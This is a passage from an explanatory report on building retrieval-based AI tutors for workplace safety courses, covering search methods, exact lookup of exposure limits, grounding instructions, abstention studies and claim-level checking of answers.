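The list also shows gaps the team may want to fill. No search can find a blank cell, such as the one for silica's short-term limit in OSHA's table. For the tutor to answer that OSHA sets no short-term limit for silica, someone must add that statement to the manual.

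### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its usual formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word t in the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average length. The constants k and b control how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score and how much a long passage loses. IDF measures how rare the word is. If n of the N passages contain it, then

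IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 passages, of which four contain "tridymite" and 400 contain "limit". The IDF is 5.4 for "tridymite" and 0.9 for "limit", so the rare word counts about six times as much. This makes BM25 good at finding substance names, clause numbers and model numbers. It fails when the learner uses different words from the passage. "How much stone dust can I safely breathe?" shares no useful word with a passage on the exposure limit for respirable crystalline silica. A search for "0.05 mg/m³" will also miss a passage that gives the same limit as 50 µg/m³.

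Embedding search compares meanings instead. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question, and the system ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

This method can connect stone dust with silica, but two passages can be very close in meaning and still give different figures. For example, a question about the British silica limit closely matches a passage on the American one, since the two limits differ only in the issuing body and the number.

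Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, compared the methods on a 628-page mathematics textbook. They used 477 questions, each written from a single page, and checked whether the search returned that page. The table shows results for BM25 and for the best and worst of the five embedding models in the main comparison.

| Search method | Right page ranked first | In the top 3 | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
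|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large (embedding) | 68.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| BM25 | 57.9% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| multilingual-e5 (embedding) | 45.7% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

BM25 needs no training, yet it beat two of the five embedding models at every depth. However, the test favoured it because a language model had written the questions from the pages, and 72% of the words in the questions also appeared on the source page. Real learners are less likely to use the book's vocabulary.

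When the best embedding model ranked the wrong page first, that page was within two pages of the right one 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring. A student who wants a proof may well benefit from reading the theorem on the page before. But near misses are not reassuring when the student needs a table of limits, because the page before contains the limits for other substances.

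Many systems run both searches and merge the results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and adds up 1 / (60 + rank) for each passage across the two lists. A passage that comes first in the keyword search and tenth in the embedding search gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. One that comes third in both gets 2/63, or 0.0317, and ranks higher. So a passage that contains the exact clause number can rank below one that is only roughly relevant by both measures.

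*A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (Li and Iwata, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses this kind of fusion to answer questions from the syllabuses of 97 courses at a Japanese university. Embedding search clearly beat BM25 on questions that paraphrased the syllabus, and was competitive with it even on questions that reused the syllabus's keywords. The combined search had no clear advantage over embedding search alone, and Li and Iwata suspect that fusion brought in irrelevant passages from the weaker list. They add that keyword search may do better on documents with more distinctive terms. A safety manual is one such document.

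Another refinement is reranking, in which a second model reads the retrieved passages and reorders them. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small general model, to rerank the top five pages from the best embedding search, the share of questions for which the right page ranked first fell from 68.6% to 59.3%. The model also sometimes listed page numbers that the search had not returned. A program can easily reject those numbers but can't repair a bad ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest trying models trained specifically for reranking, and newer general models may also do better than GPT-4o mini.

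None of these methods works well on a follow-up such as "And over 15 minutes?" unless the system first uses the conversation to rewrite it as a complete question.

### A test of 24 configurations

Singh and colleagues tested several of these choices together in a chatbot that teaches machine safety. Its corpus combines OSHA regulations and technical guidance, NIOSH safety alerts and the manufacturers' manuals for a manual milling machine, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm designed to work beside people. The team wrote questions and reference answers for all three machines, and safety professionals or researchers reviewed them. The published test used only the 60 questions on the robot arm, of which 23 were easy, 30 moderate and seven challenging.

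They combined six search methods with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and had each search return either three or seven passages. That made 24 configurations and 1,440 answers. They instructed the models to use only the retrieved sources. GPT-5, the judge model, compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. The table gives the average for each setting across all configurations that used it.

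| Choice | Setting | Answers marked right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 mini | 73% | 12.0 s |
| | GPT-5 nano | 62% | 9.5 s |
| Passages returned | 3 | 67% | 10.6 s |
| | 7 | 68% | 11.0 s |
| Search | OpenAI keyword | 77% | 8.6 s |
| | OpenAI embedding | 77% | 8.1 s |
| | BM25, run locally | 71% | 6.1 s |
| | Embedding, separate database | 68% | 11.6 s |
| | Graph, varied results | 62% | 15.4 s |
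| | Graph, wide expansion | 50% | 15.0 s |

The search method made the largest difference, with the best scoring 27 percentage points higher than the worst. The two graph methods did worse than plain embedding search in the same database, even though they can follow links between related passages, which should help with questions that span several sections. Local BM25 was the fastest method. It scored six points lower than OpenAI's searches, but the difference was not statistically significant. The larger model added 11 points but cost five times as much per question.

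The best single configuration was GPT-5 mini with OpenAI's keyword search and seven passages. It answered 52 of 60 questions correctly (86.66%), at about half a cent and ten seconds per question. The same setup with embedding search got 50 right. To decide between them, eleven experts compared the two systems' answers to ten of the questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the keyword version 45 times and the embedding version 29 times, and called 36 ties. Singh and colleagues consider this decisive support for keyword search. The evidence looks weaker than that, because all 110 judgements concern the same ten questions and the experts were asked only which answer was closer to the reference.

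The score of 86.66% does not measure how often the chatbot invents things. All 60 questions have answers in the manuals, so the chatbot never had to abstain. The eight wrong answers could be inventions, omissions or needless refusals. One question is about the robot's external connection ports, and the reference answer lists six. A response could be marked wrong for leaving out a port or for adding one the robot lacks, but only the added port would be an invention.

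Some of the answers marked right could also contain inventions. In one example from the expert comparison, the reference answer to a question about the robot's safety modes only names the three modes. One chatbot answer names them too, but adds that the robot reaches reduced mode within 500 milliseconds. That figure may well be in the manual, but a judge who has only the reference answer cannot check it. The true invention rate could therefore be lower or higher than the 13% of answers marked wrong.

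### How many passages to return

When the corpus can answer a question, retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but the final answer may improve only slightly. Singh and colleagues gained one percentage point by using seven passages instead of three, while their average cost per question rose from $0.0013 to $0.0020. Chen and colleagues scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer and found little difference between retrieving three pages and ten.

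Retrieving more passages can make a chatbot less likely to refuse questions that the corpus can't answer. Li and Iwata tested their chatbot on 25 such questions, all of which it should have refused, and it generally refused fewer of them as the number of passages increased. They suggest that some passages looked related to the question and led the model to produce a plausible answer. The same model refused 70 of 75 questions about the courses when it was given no passages, which supports this explanation.

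This evidence is limited because the chatbot ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the test had only 25 questions, so each refusal moves the rate by four percentage points. Larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text. But a builder who tests only answerable questions, as Singh's and Chen's teams did, will see the benefit of extra passages without seeing the harm they can cause on questions the material doesn't answer.

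The number of passages also means little without their length. Seven of Singh and colleagues' sections could run to about 21,000 words, while five of Chen and colleagues' textbook pages came to about 3,700 tokens, or fewer than 3,000 words. Builders comparing settings should count tokens rather than passages.

A relevance threshold is meant to handle questions outside the corpus. If no passage scores above a chosen value, the system returns nothing and the tutor abstains. This works when a learner on a silica course asks about football, but it fails on the questions that matter most here, where the corpus covers the subject but lacks the required fact. A question about the British silica limit will score highly against the passage on the American limit because the subject is the same. If the builder raises the threshold far enough to exclude that passage, the system may also reject terse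 table entries that answer other questions.

The threshold must also suit the search method. BM25 scores tend to rise with the number of words in the question, so passages pass a fixed cut-off more easily when the question is long. Reciprocal rank fusion scores are even less suitable for a threshold because they depend only on rank. A passage that comes first in both lists always scores 2/61, whether it answers the question or is just the least irrelevant text in the corpus. A system that merges its results this way has to apply the threshold to the original scores.

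### Putting the whole course in the prompt

Many current models can take in a whole manual at once, so a builder could skip the search and include the full course with every question. The best argument for this is that search caused most of the errors in the Italian tests on safety law and most of SALUS IQ's errors on construction safety. With the whole course in the input, a failed search can't leave out a passage the model needs, and notes stay in the same document as the figures they qualify. The model is also better placed to abstain when the course lacks the answer, because it can check the whole course instead of, say, three retrieved passages.

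Sending the whole textbook with each question costs much more than sending a few pages. At about 740 tokens a page, the 628-page book would come to around 465,000 tokens, which is more than some models accept. Singh and colleagues give the October 2025 price of GPT-5 mini as $0.25 per million input tokens. At that price, the whole book would cost about 12 cents per question, and five pages about a tenth of a cent. Providers often charge less for input that repeats from one question to the next, which reduces the difference.

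Giving the model a full course also means giving it every similar figure at once. The Australian list alone contains hundreds of limits in the same format. Li and Iwata's result on refusals suggests that more text could make unsupported answers more likely, but they did not test a whole corpus. Chen and colleagues came a little closer to that test with a graph-based system that gave the model about 47,000 tokens per question. Its answers scored about 0.525 for word overlap with the reference, compared with 0.533 to 0.550 when the model was given five pages from the embedding searches. They say the extra text overwhelmed the model, which seems too strong for such a small drop. The text also included summaries of the book, so the result may not apply to a model given only the original pages.

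There is a good case for including a short manual in full. Forty pages would cost less than a cent at the same price, and the builder would have one fewer component that could fail. For a long course, a reasonable compromise is to search for the right module and include all of it. Neither approach ensures that the model reads the right row in a large table of limits.

### Looking up tabulated values exactly

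Software can fetch an entry from a table of limits or doses directly by the substance's name or code, without ranking passages by similarity. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, tested this at a hospital in Shanghai. They divided the official package inserts of drugs into five fields, including dosage and interactions, and stored 583 entries under the hospital's drug codes. When a prescription contained a code, the system placed the matching entry in the input of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model that ran on the hospital's own server. If a code had no entry, the system sent the prescription to a pharmacist for review.

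The researchers ran the model on 213 prescriptions, first without the entries and then with them. Two senior pharmacists checked for hallucinations, which the study defines as statements that contradict the package insert or established clinical guidance. The pharmacists found hallucinations in 42 prescriptions (19.7%) without lookup and 10 (4.7%) with it. Of the 42, 33 had no hallucinations with lookup and nine still had them. One prescription had hallucinations only with lookup.

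Of the 42 hallucinations without lookup, 19 were wrong dosing advice, 16 were drug interactions not in the insert, and seven were false claims about what a drug is used for. Eight of the 10 that remained with lookup concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs. Errors about doses and uses fell from 26 to two, while errors about interactions only halved. A single entry usually answers a question about a dose, but the model has to combine several entries to answer one about an interaction, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it still went beyond what those entries contained.

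The study compares lookup with using no reference text, so it does not show that lookup beats an ordinary search of the same inserts, although Liu and colleagues argue that it should, since a code either matches or doesn't. Every drug in the sample had an entry, so the results don't show how well the system handles drugs without one. The definition of hallucination is also narrower than that of an invented detail, because a true statement that the insert didn't support might not have counted. Still, the drop in hallucinations is large, and the reason for it applies equally to exposure limits.

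For an Australian course, the builder would turn each limit into a separate record:

| Substance and registry number | Kind of limit | Value from 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide, 630-08-0 | 8-hour average | 20 ppm |
| Chlorine, 7782-50-5 | Peak | 1 ppm |
| Limestone dust, 471-34-1 | 8-hour average | 10 mg/m³, if the dust has no asbestos and less than 1% crystalline silica |
| Manganese, 7439-96-5, inhalable | 8-hour average | 0.1 mg/m³ |
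| Manganese, 7439-96-5, respirable | 8-hour average | 0.02 mg/m³ |
| Acrylamide, 79-06-1 | None | No limit. Eliminate, replace or reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |

The registry number is a chemical's standard identifier, and a list of synonyms connects it to the names learners use. When a learner asks about carbon monoxide, the software finds the number, selects the issuing body and the kind of limit, and fetches the record. The software can then insert "20 ppm" directly into the answer, so the model writes the explanation but never generates the figure. If there is no matching record, the tutor declines to answer. If there are two, as with manganese, it should give both or ask which the learner means. When a limit changes, the course team edits one record and tests the tutor again.

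Exact lookup also repeats any mistakes in the table. Safe Work Australia occasionally corrects transcription errors in its list, and the July 2025 edition appears to contain one. It gives "alpha-chlorotoluene" as a synonym for benzoyl chloride, but chemists use that name for benzyl chloride, which has its own entry two rows below. A lookup that relied on the published synonyms would answer a question about alpha-chlorotoluene with a peak limit of 0.5 ppm, when the correct limit is an 8-hour average of 1 ppm. A chemist should check the synonyms before the course opens.

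Questions that involve more than one record will probably remain difficult, as they were for the pharmacists' system. Safe Work Australia tells employers to consider the combined effects of exposure to several contaminants, and advises them to get qualified help in lowering an 8-hour limit for longer shifts. A learner may ask whether 15 ppm of carbon monoxide and 15 ppm of toluene are acceptable together over a 12-hour shift. The lookup will correctly return a limit of 20 ppm for each, and a model could easily answer yes. Neither record supports that answer, so the tutor should give the two limits and decline to assess the combination unless the course explains how.

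## Instructing the model to stay within the source

After the search returns its passages, the builder influences the answer mainly through the system prompt, a fixed text that the software puts before the learner's question in the model's input. One instruction in it can make a large difference. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested two small models on three-part questions, such as one about whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts. Both models answered with and without an instruction to use only that material and to say which parts of the question it didn't cover.

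| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim on a part the material did not cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported addition to a part it did cover | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| No answer to a part it did cover | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The models almost stopped filling gaps when given the instruction. Most of the remaining errors overstated something in the material, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". The figures of 2% and 8% are probably too low, because a stricter judge model found such additions in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. The test also had only 30 cases, all of which Mohammadi wrote alone.

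### A prompt for the silica course

Suppose that the tutor has the American silica passage, with OSHA's limit of 50 µg/m³ and action level of 25 µg/m³. Its prompt could begin like this:

> Answer only from the course passages below. If the passages don't answer part of the question, say which part and do not fill it in from general knowledge.

This should stop the tutor from giving the British limit from memory. The words "for that part" matter because a learner who asks for both countries' limits should still get OSHA's.

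The clause can also cause needless refusals when the search misses the right page. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model under a similar instruction by giving it three true but off-topic passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, even on facts it could state when it had no passages. A learner who got this refusal would wrongly conclude that the manual didn't contain the answer.

Other instructions in a prompt can weaken the instruction to stay within the source. *BLADE* (Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr, 2026) describes a course assistant at the University of Florida whose prompt includes "ONLY use information provided in the context" but also tells the model to do its best to find an answer to anything that seems relevant to the course. This could encourage the model to infer more from a passage than it supports. The researchers did not evaluate the accuracy of the assistant's answers, so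 the effect of combining the two instructions is unknown.

> Before you answer, copy the exact words that support each figure and give the passage number.

Once the model has quoted "50 µg/m³" from a passage, it is more likely to use the same figure in its next sentence. If no passage gives a British limit, the model has nothing suitable to quote. A program can also check the quotation against the passage before the learner sees the answer. But the model may quote accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion. For example, it could quote the sentence about the 25 µg/m³ action level and then tell the learner that exposure above that level is illegal.

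> Give the issuing body, unit and averaging time with every exposure limit. If the passage lacks one of these, write "not stated". Keep words such as "most", "nearly all" and "if".

This clause guards against pairing a real number with the wrong body or averaging time, and against the overstatement that Mohammadi found. Without its middle sentence, the clause could cause these errors. If a passage gives a limit of 20 ppm but no averaging time, a model told to supply one is likely to guess "8 hours". Putting the missing details in the passage's label, as described in the previous section, is better still.

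> If you make up numbers for an example, introduce them as "Invented numbers".

A tutor needs made-up numbers to teach a calculation such as the stonemason's average exposure, and the label stops learners from taking them for measurements or limits. If a learner later asks about "the stonemason's level", the tutor may give 80 µg/m³ as though it came from the manual, so it should repeat the label whenever it reuses the numbers.

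> If the passages do not settle the question, write "The course material does not settle this." Then say what they do cover. Do not give any figure that is not in the passages.

The fixed sentence leaves less room for half-answers such as "I'm not certain, but it is usually 0.1 mg/m³", which still give the learner an unsupported figure. It also makes abstentions easy for software to recognise and count. But a model may write the sentence and then give the figure, or use the sentence when the passage contains the answer.

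The instruction to say what the passages cover is for cases where they narrow the answer without settling it. *CLADE* (2026) studies such cases, such as a page that names an organism's genus or family when the question asks for something more specific. A silica tutor could say that the course gives the American limit but not the British one, which is more useful than a bare refusal.

> Use earlier messages to work out what the learner means, but never as a source of facts.

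The prompt should tell the model not to treat its earlier replies as a source, because an invented figure in one reply could otherwise become the evidence for the next. This instruction is hard for a model to follow reliably, since its earlier replies are in its input along with the passages. The software therefore needs to search the corpus again for each new question about the course.

### When memory competes with the passage

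A model may have the right passage and still answer from memory. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records and other facts, first without text and then with a page containing the answer. When the page was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models still gave the remembered answer in 4% to 7% of cases.

When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Given the original page, which listed 30 mg, it answered 30. It also answered 45 mg when the page was altered to give that figure, but it went back to 20 when the altered figure was 3, 12 or 300 mg. In general, the models followed a page less often when its figure was further from the answer they gave from memory, and when they were more confident in that answer. A model could therefore be especially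 likely to give the old figure for an exposure limit that has recently changed, because that figure may appear many times in its training data.

The larger problem in the study was that models followed the page when it was wrong and their memory was right. GPT-4o did this in 61% of such cases and Claude Opus in 31%. Wu and colleagues count this as a fault, but a curriculum-bound tutor is supposed to follow its corpus.

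Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 followed the page less when the prompt allowed it to use reasonable judgement based on what it knew than when the prompt required strict adherence. Claude Opus answered 82.7% of the dosage questions correctly with the right page alone, but only 71.9% when it also had four similar documents. Across all subjects, the extra documents nearly tripled the share of its answers that matched neither the right page nor its memory. Some of those answers probably came from the other documents, which is worrying for a course with many similar exposure limits.

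More recent work suggests that a model's memory interferes less with the source if the prompt doesn't invite the model to use it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single passage 94% to 100% of the time, and their certainty about the remembered answer made little difference. But a model at 94% would still depart from the passage six times in 100, so exact lookup is safer for a table of limits.

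Stricter instructions won't protect learners from an error in the corpus. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited passages to support a wrong answer and gave them to three small models with an explicit instruction to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models still answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Setiawan points out that such an instruction makes the model check whether the passages are sufficient, not whether they are correct.

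### When the passage is related but insufficient

A passage can match a question closely and still not answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if and only if the information in them supports a plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, but the passages must determine it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?" because there is also a Paris in Texas. Similarly, "the silica limit is 0.05 mg/m³" is insufficient for a learner who asks whether the limit is OSHA's or NIOSH's.

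Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop was justified because the passages made more questions answerable. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident.

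Some of these errors occur when the model assumes that something didn't happen or doesn't exist because the source doesn't mention it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a question about fundraising in 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model concluded that there had been none. A silica tutor could make the same mistake by telling a learner that OSHA has no short-term limit because the passage doesn't mention one.

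*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with and without a search tool. With search, the average share of answerable questions they answered correctly rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The unanswerable questions either had no answer anywhere, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or rested on a false or incomplete premise. Questions that a tutor's course doesn't cover are different because the answer often exists elsewhere, but in both cases a search can return text that looks like an answer.

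The retrieved text strongly affected abstention. Six of the models correctly abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant evidence pointed towards an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when it all indicated that the question had no answer. This supports the previous section's advice to write known absences into the manual, but their position matters too. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question to the search collection, each indicating that the question had no answer, abstention improved by less than four percentage points, perhaps because the documents ranked too low in the search. A course author should therefore put "OSHA sets no short-term limit for silica" in the same passage as the 8-hour limit.

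Xie and colleagues also tried three changes to the instructions on the same six models:

| Instructions | Correct abstentions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Says that abstaining is acceptable | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| Gives examples of good abstentions | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| Asks the model to judge first whether the question is answerable | 61.5% | 69.9% |

Examples worked best on average, but not for every model. They helped GPT-4o mini most, while Qwen3-235B did better with the plain statement that abstaining was acceptable. A builder should try several versions of the instruction on the model the tutor will use, and include long conversations in the tests. Xie and colleagues found that earlier answerable questions made GPT-4o mini less likely to abstain on the last question, so a tutor may be more likely to invent an answer after giving several good ones.

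Setiawan's models did much better when the evidence was missing, answering no more than 3% of these questions under the explicit instruction. The required format may have helped, because the models had to choose between "answer" and "abstain" in a separate field. The passages in this test were also related to the question but contained no answer. When a learner asks for the British silica limit, however, the American passage does contain a number of the right kind. The risk for a tutor is probably between Setiawan's 3% for missing evidence and 41.6% for misleading evidence.

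### Whether to abstain or answer from general knowledge

Builders disagree about what a tutor should do when the course lacks the answer. BLADE's prompt requires the model to "admit that the knowledge base is insufficient". The alternative is to let the model answer from general knowledge under a clear label, such as "This is not from your course".

Abstaining is most justified for specialist figures, which models often recall incorrectly. Labelling a wrong figure doesn't correct it, and learners may leave out the label when they copy the figure into their notes. Learners can also lose marks in a shared exam for a correct figure that comes from another country's rules.

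However, a tutor that abstains whenever the passages are insufficient withholds many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly in such cases. They therefore recommend using both a judgement of sufficiency and the model's confidence to decide whether it should answer. Refusals can also annoy learners. *Retrieval-Augmented Tutoring for Algorithm Tracing and Problem-Solving in AI Education* (Jain, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a medical teaching assistant in which 36.8% of students reported frustration connected with its limited knowledge base. A frustrated student can instead ask ChatGPT, which may not mention that its answer differs from the course.

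A study of mathematics tutoring shows that people may not prefer the answers most closely tied to the textbook. In *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer 51 real questions from an online discussion board for school students, each under three prompts. One prompt included no textbook material. A low-guidance prompt supplied a textbook section and suggested using its examples and language "only if it is relevant". A high-guidance prompt told the model to "reference content from this textbook section in your response".

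Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers and preferred those from the low-guidance prompt. They saw the high-guidance answers as the most grounded in the textbook but liked them no better than answers written without the textbook. The reason is unclear. Poor search results might explain this, since only a third of the sections found were even partly relevant to the question, but Levonian and colleagues found no significant link between a section's relevance and the rankings. They didn't survey any students.

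The result is a good reason to let a tutor explain ideas in its own words, but it provides little evidence about how to handle exposure limits. The way to multiply fractions is the same in every textbook, but the correct silica limit depends on the country and the issuing body. The high-guidance prompt also included an instruction to use the textbook section but none to abstain if it was unhelpful.

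If the school allows it, the tutor can safely use labelled general knowledge for explanations, such as why very fine dust reaches the deep lung. The software should display this material in a separate box, because the model may omit the label. A sensible rule for specifics is that if the manual doesn't give a limit, dose, clause number or equipment rating, the tutor should decline to supply one and tell the learner where to look. The course team can add a line to the manual saying that HSE publishes the British limits in EH40, so that this referral also comes from the source.

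### Quotations, follow-ups and quizzes in CourseChat

Shapiro and Lindemann tested a prompt that required a model to list its sources and exact quotations before answering. They used twelve fixed cases from CourseChat, the business school's tutor. Each case kept the student's question, the earlier conversation and the selected passages the same, so differences in search could not affect the result. The prompt was given to a version of Qwen3.6, a larger model than CourseChat's regular one, Llama 3.1 8B. A program checked the format, quotations and citations in each draft, and replaced any draft that failed with a fixed message about the gap. For comparison, Llama answered the same cases in its usual way.

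All twelve of the larger model's drafts were in the required format, and nine passed the checks. One of those nine was seriously wrong because it presented a benefit of holding cash as guaranteed, when the source said it applied only under certain conditions. The program couldn't catch this error because it checked whether the quotation was genuine, not whether the answer preserved its meaning. The program withheld the other three drafts. Two lacked evidence, but the third responded to an answerable follow-up question about an earlier example.

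The new answers were substantially better than the regular model's in three cases, modestly better in two, equal in three, mixed in one and worse in three. The larger model corrected some accounting and pricing mistakes but introduced new errors, so the school did not adopt it. The result is weak evidence about the effect of quotations alone, because the model, prompt, format and checks all changed together. Twelve cases are also too few to estimate an error rate.

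The regular system also had serious problems. In a separate audit of ten live requests chosen to probe for faults, every citation led to a real source, but only three replies were fully supported. Four missed evidence in the course, two contradicted their source and one was only partly supported.

Changing how CourseChat handles follow-up questions brought a much clearer improvement. After an explanation of net present value, a student might ask, "Can you show me that with numbers?" CourseChat's topic resolver identifies the subject from the recent conversation and searches for passages on it, while the model still receives the student's own wording. If the question could refer to several things, the tutor asks which one the student means.

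Shapiro and Lindemann tested the resolver on 60 follow-ups in each of six courses. In five courses, the old version identified the right topic 23.3% to 40.0% of the time, and the new one 90% to 100%. In the sixth, the score rose from 31 out of 60 to all 60. The language model stayed the same. These scores measure only whether the system kept to the topic, not whether its answers were correct. In the five-course run, the system still found no suitable passage for 93 of the 400 turns, and only 12 of those were intentional refusals.

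CourseChat uses its earlier replies to interpret follow-up questions but not as teaching material, and it retrieves evidence again for each new question about the course. If a silica tutor worked this way and invented a short-term limit in one reply, it would still need a passage from the manual to support that figure in a later one.

CourseChat's practice quizzes use prepared multiple-choice questions instead of live generation. There are 435 questions across 65 modules, and each question is stored with its answer, hint, explanation and source excerpt. Software marks the student's choice against the stored answer, so the model cannot invent a figure during the quiz. An error in the stored material would still reach every student who got that question, and instructors had not yet reviewed the questions when Shapiro and Lindemann wrote their paper. Someone must also recheck the questions whenever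 the source changes. Despite the extra work, this method suits exposure limits because an occupational hygienist can check every figure before a learner sees it.

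## Checking an answer before the learner sees it

Unlike a stored quiz question, a live answer exists only for a moment before it reaches the screen, so software has to check it. Suppose that a learner asks for OSHA's silica limits and the model drafts this:

> OSHA limits respirable crystalline silica to 50 µg/m³ as an 8-hour average and to 150 µg/m³ over 15 minutes (passage 12).

Passage 12 is the silica passage from the American manual, so the 8-hour limit is right and the 15-minute limit is invented.

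### Checking claim by claim

First, the software splits the answer into single claims. The draft contains two, one for each limit. A checker that judges the whole sentence may pass it because half of it is right. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, used summaries of news articles to test a checker that their company sells. Most of the faulty summaries had a single wrong detail. The checker caught 33 of the 57 faulty summaries, while one of its component models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. The full system was right about 15 summaries that the component got wrong, in eight cases because it read one sentence at a time.

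Each claim has to make sense alone, so the second claim becomes "OSHA limits respirable crystalline silica to 150 µg/m³ over 15 minutes". A condition should stay in the same claim as its figure, because otherwise a later step could delete the condition and leave the figure.

Next, a program checks that each cited passage exists, that the system retrieved it for this question, and that it contains any words the answer quotes. The program has to match numbers in full, because "5 µg/m³" also occurs inside "25 µg/m³". CourseChat's quotation check does this kind of text matching, so it passed a genuine quotation even though the answer had left out the condition attached to it.

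A second model then judges whether the passage supports the claim. *ThinknCheck* (2026), a project on small checking models, uses a typical instruction, which tells the model to decide whether the document entails the claim "only using the facts in the document", explain its reasoning briefly and finish with yes or no. If the checker could use facts from outside the document, it might pass the British silica limit because the figure was in its training data.

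The last step is to act on any claim that fails. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repair methods on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The table gives the verdicts of one of the paper's three judge models.

| Repair | Claims left in the answers | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
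|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or delete it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or else replace or delete it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in this order, but the percentages themselves mean little, because this judge also found unsupported content in 78.4% of the answers that human annotators had marked clean. The examples are more informative. One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible 15-year sentence. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting kept the supported one. In another case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a source sentence about its menu.

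Rewriting an answer gives the model another chance to invent something, so Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected any rewrite that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, and reran the support check on the new text. A tutor needs both safeguards, and it should decline to answer if the rewrite also fails.

The best action depends on what failed. If the approved table holds the correct figure, the software can insert it. If a side remark fails, the software can just delete it. But if the failed claim answers part of the learner's question, the tutor should say that the course doesn't answer that part. Otherwise, a learner who asked about short exposures to silica would see only the 8-hour limit and might think it answered the question. Questions about someone's actual symptoms or exposure should go to a person.

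### Matching figures as whole records

Figures need a separate check because a number can be in the corpus and still be wrong in the answer. Australia's new list sets a limit of 20 ppm for both carbon monoxide and toluene. If a tutor gave the old limit for n-hexane, 20 ppm, instead of the current 50 ppm, a program that searched the list for "20 ppm" would find it twice and pass the answer.

The software should instead treat each figure as a record and proceed as follows:

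1. Extract the number, unit, substance, averaging time and issuing body from the claim. If one is missing, take it from the learner's question only if the question states it.
2. Convert the unit to a standard one and replace the substance's name with its registry number.
3. Extract the same fields from the cited passage and its label, including the edition and whether the limit is in force.
4. Accept the figure only if every field matches a single record. Two half-matches don't count.
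5. If nothing matches, test whether the figure is an allowed calculation. If it isn't, the claim fails.

Carbon monoxide shows why the whole record matters. Suppose that a tutor says that OSHA's 8-hour limit is 35 ppm, and that the corpus contains these four passages:

| Passage | Value | Why it does not match |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH's recommended limit | 35 ppm over 10 hours | Wrong body and averaging time |
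| Outdoor air standard of the EPA, the US environmental regulator | 35 ppm over 1 hour | Wrong body and averaging time |
| OSHA's 1988 proposal | 35 ppm | Not the limit in force |
| OSHA's limit | 50 ppm over 8 hours | Wrong number |

The first two values appear close together in *Regulations, Advisories, and Guidelines*, from the US public health agency ATSDR, and both have the same equivalent of 40 mg/m³. They share a number, substance and unit, and differ only in issuing body and averaging time. The proposed value, from an archived NIOSH page, even has the right issuing body. But OSHA's *Chemical Sampling Information* lists 50 ppm, so a record without an edition or status could allow the proposed value to pass the check.

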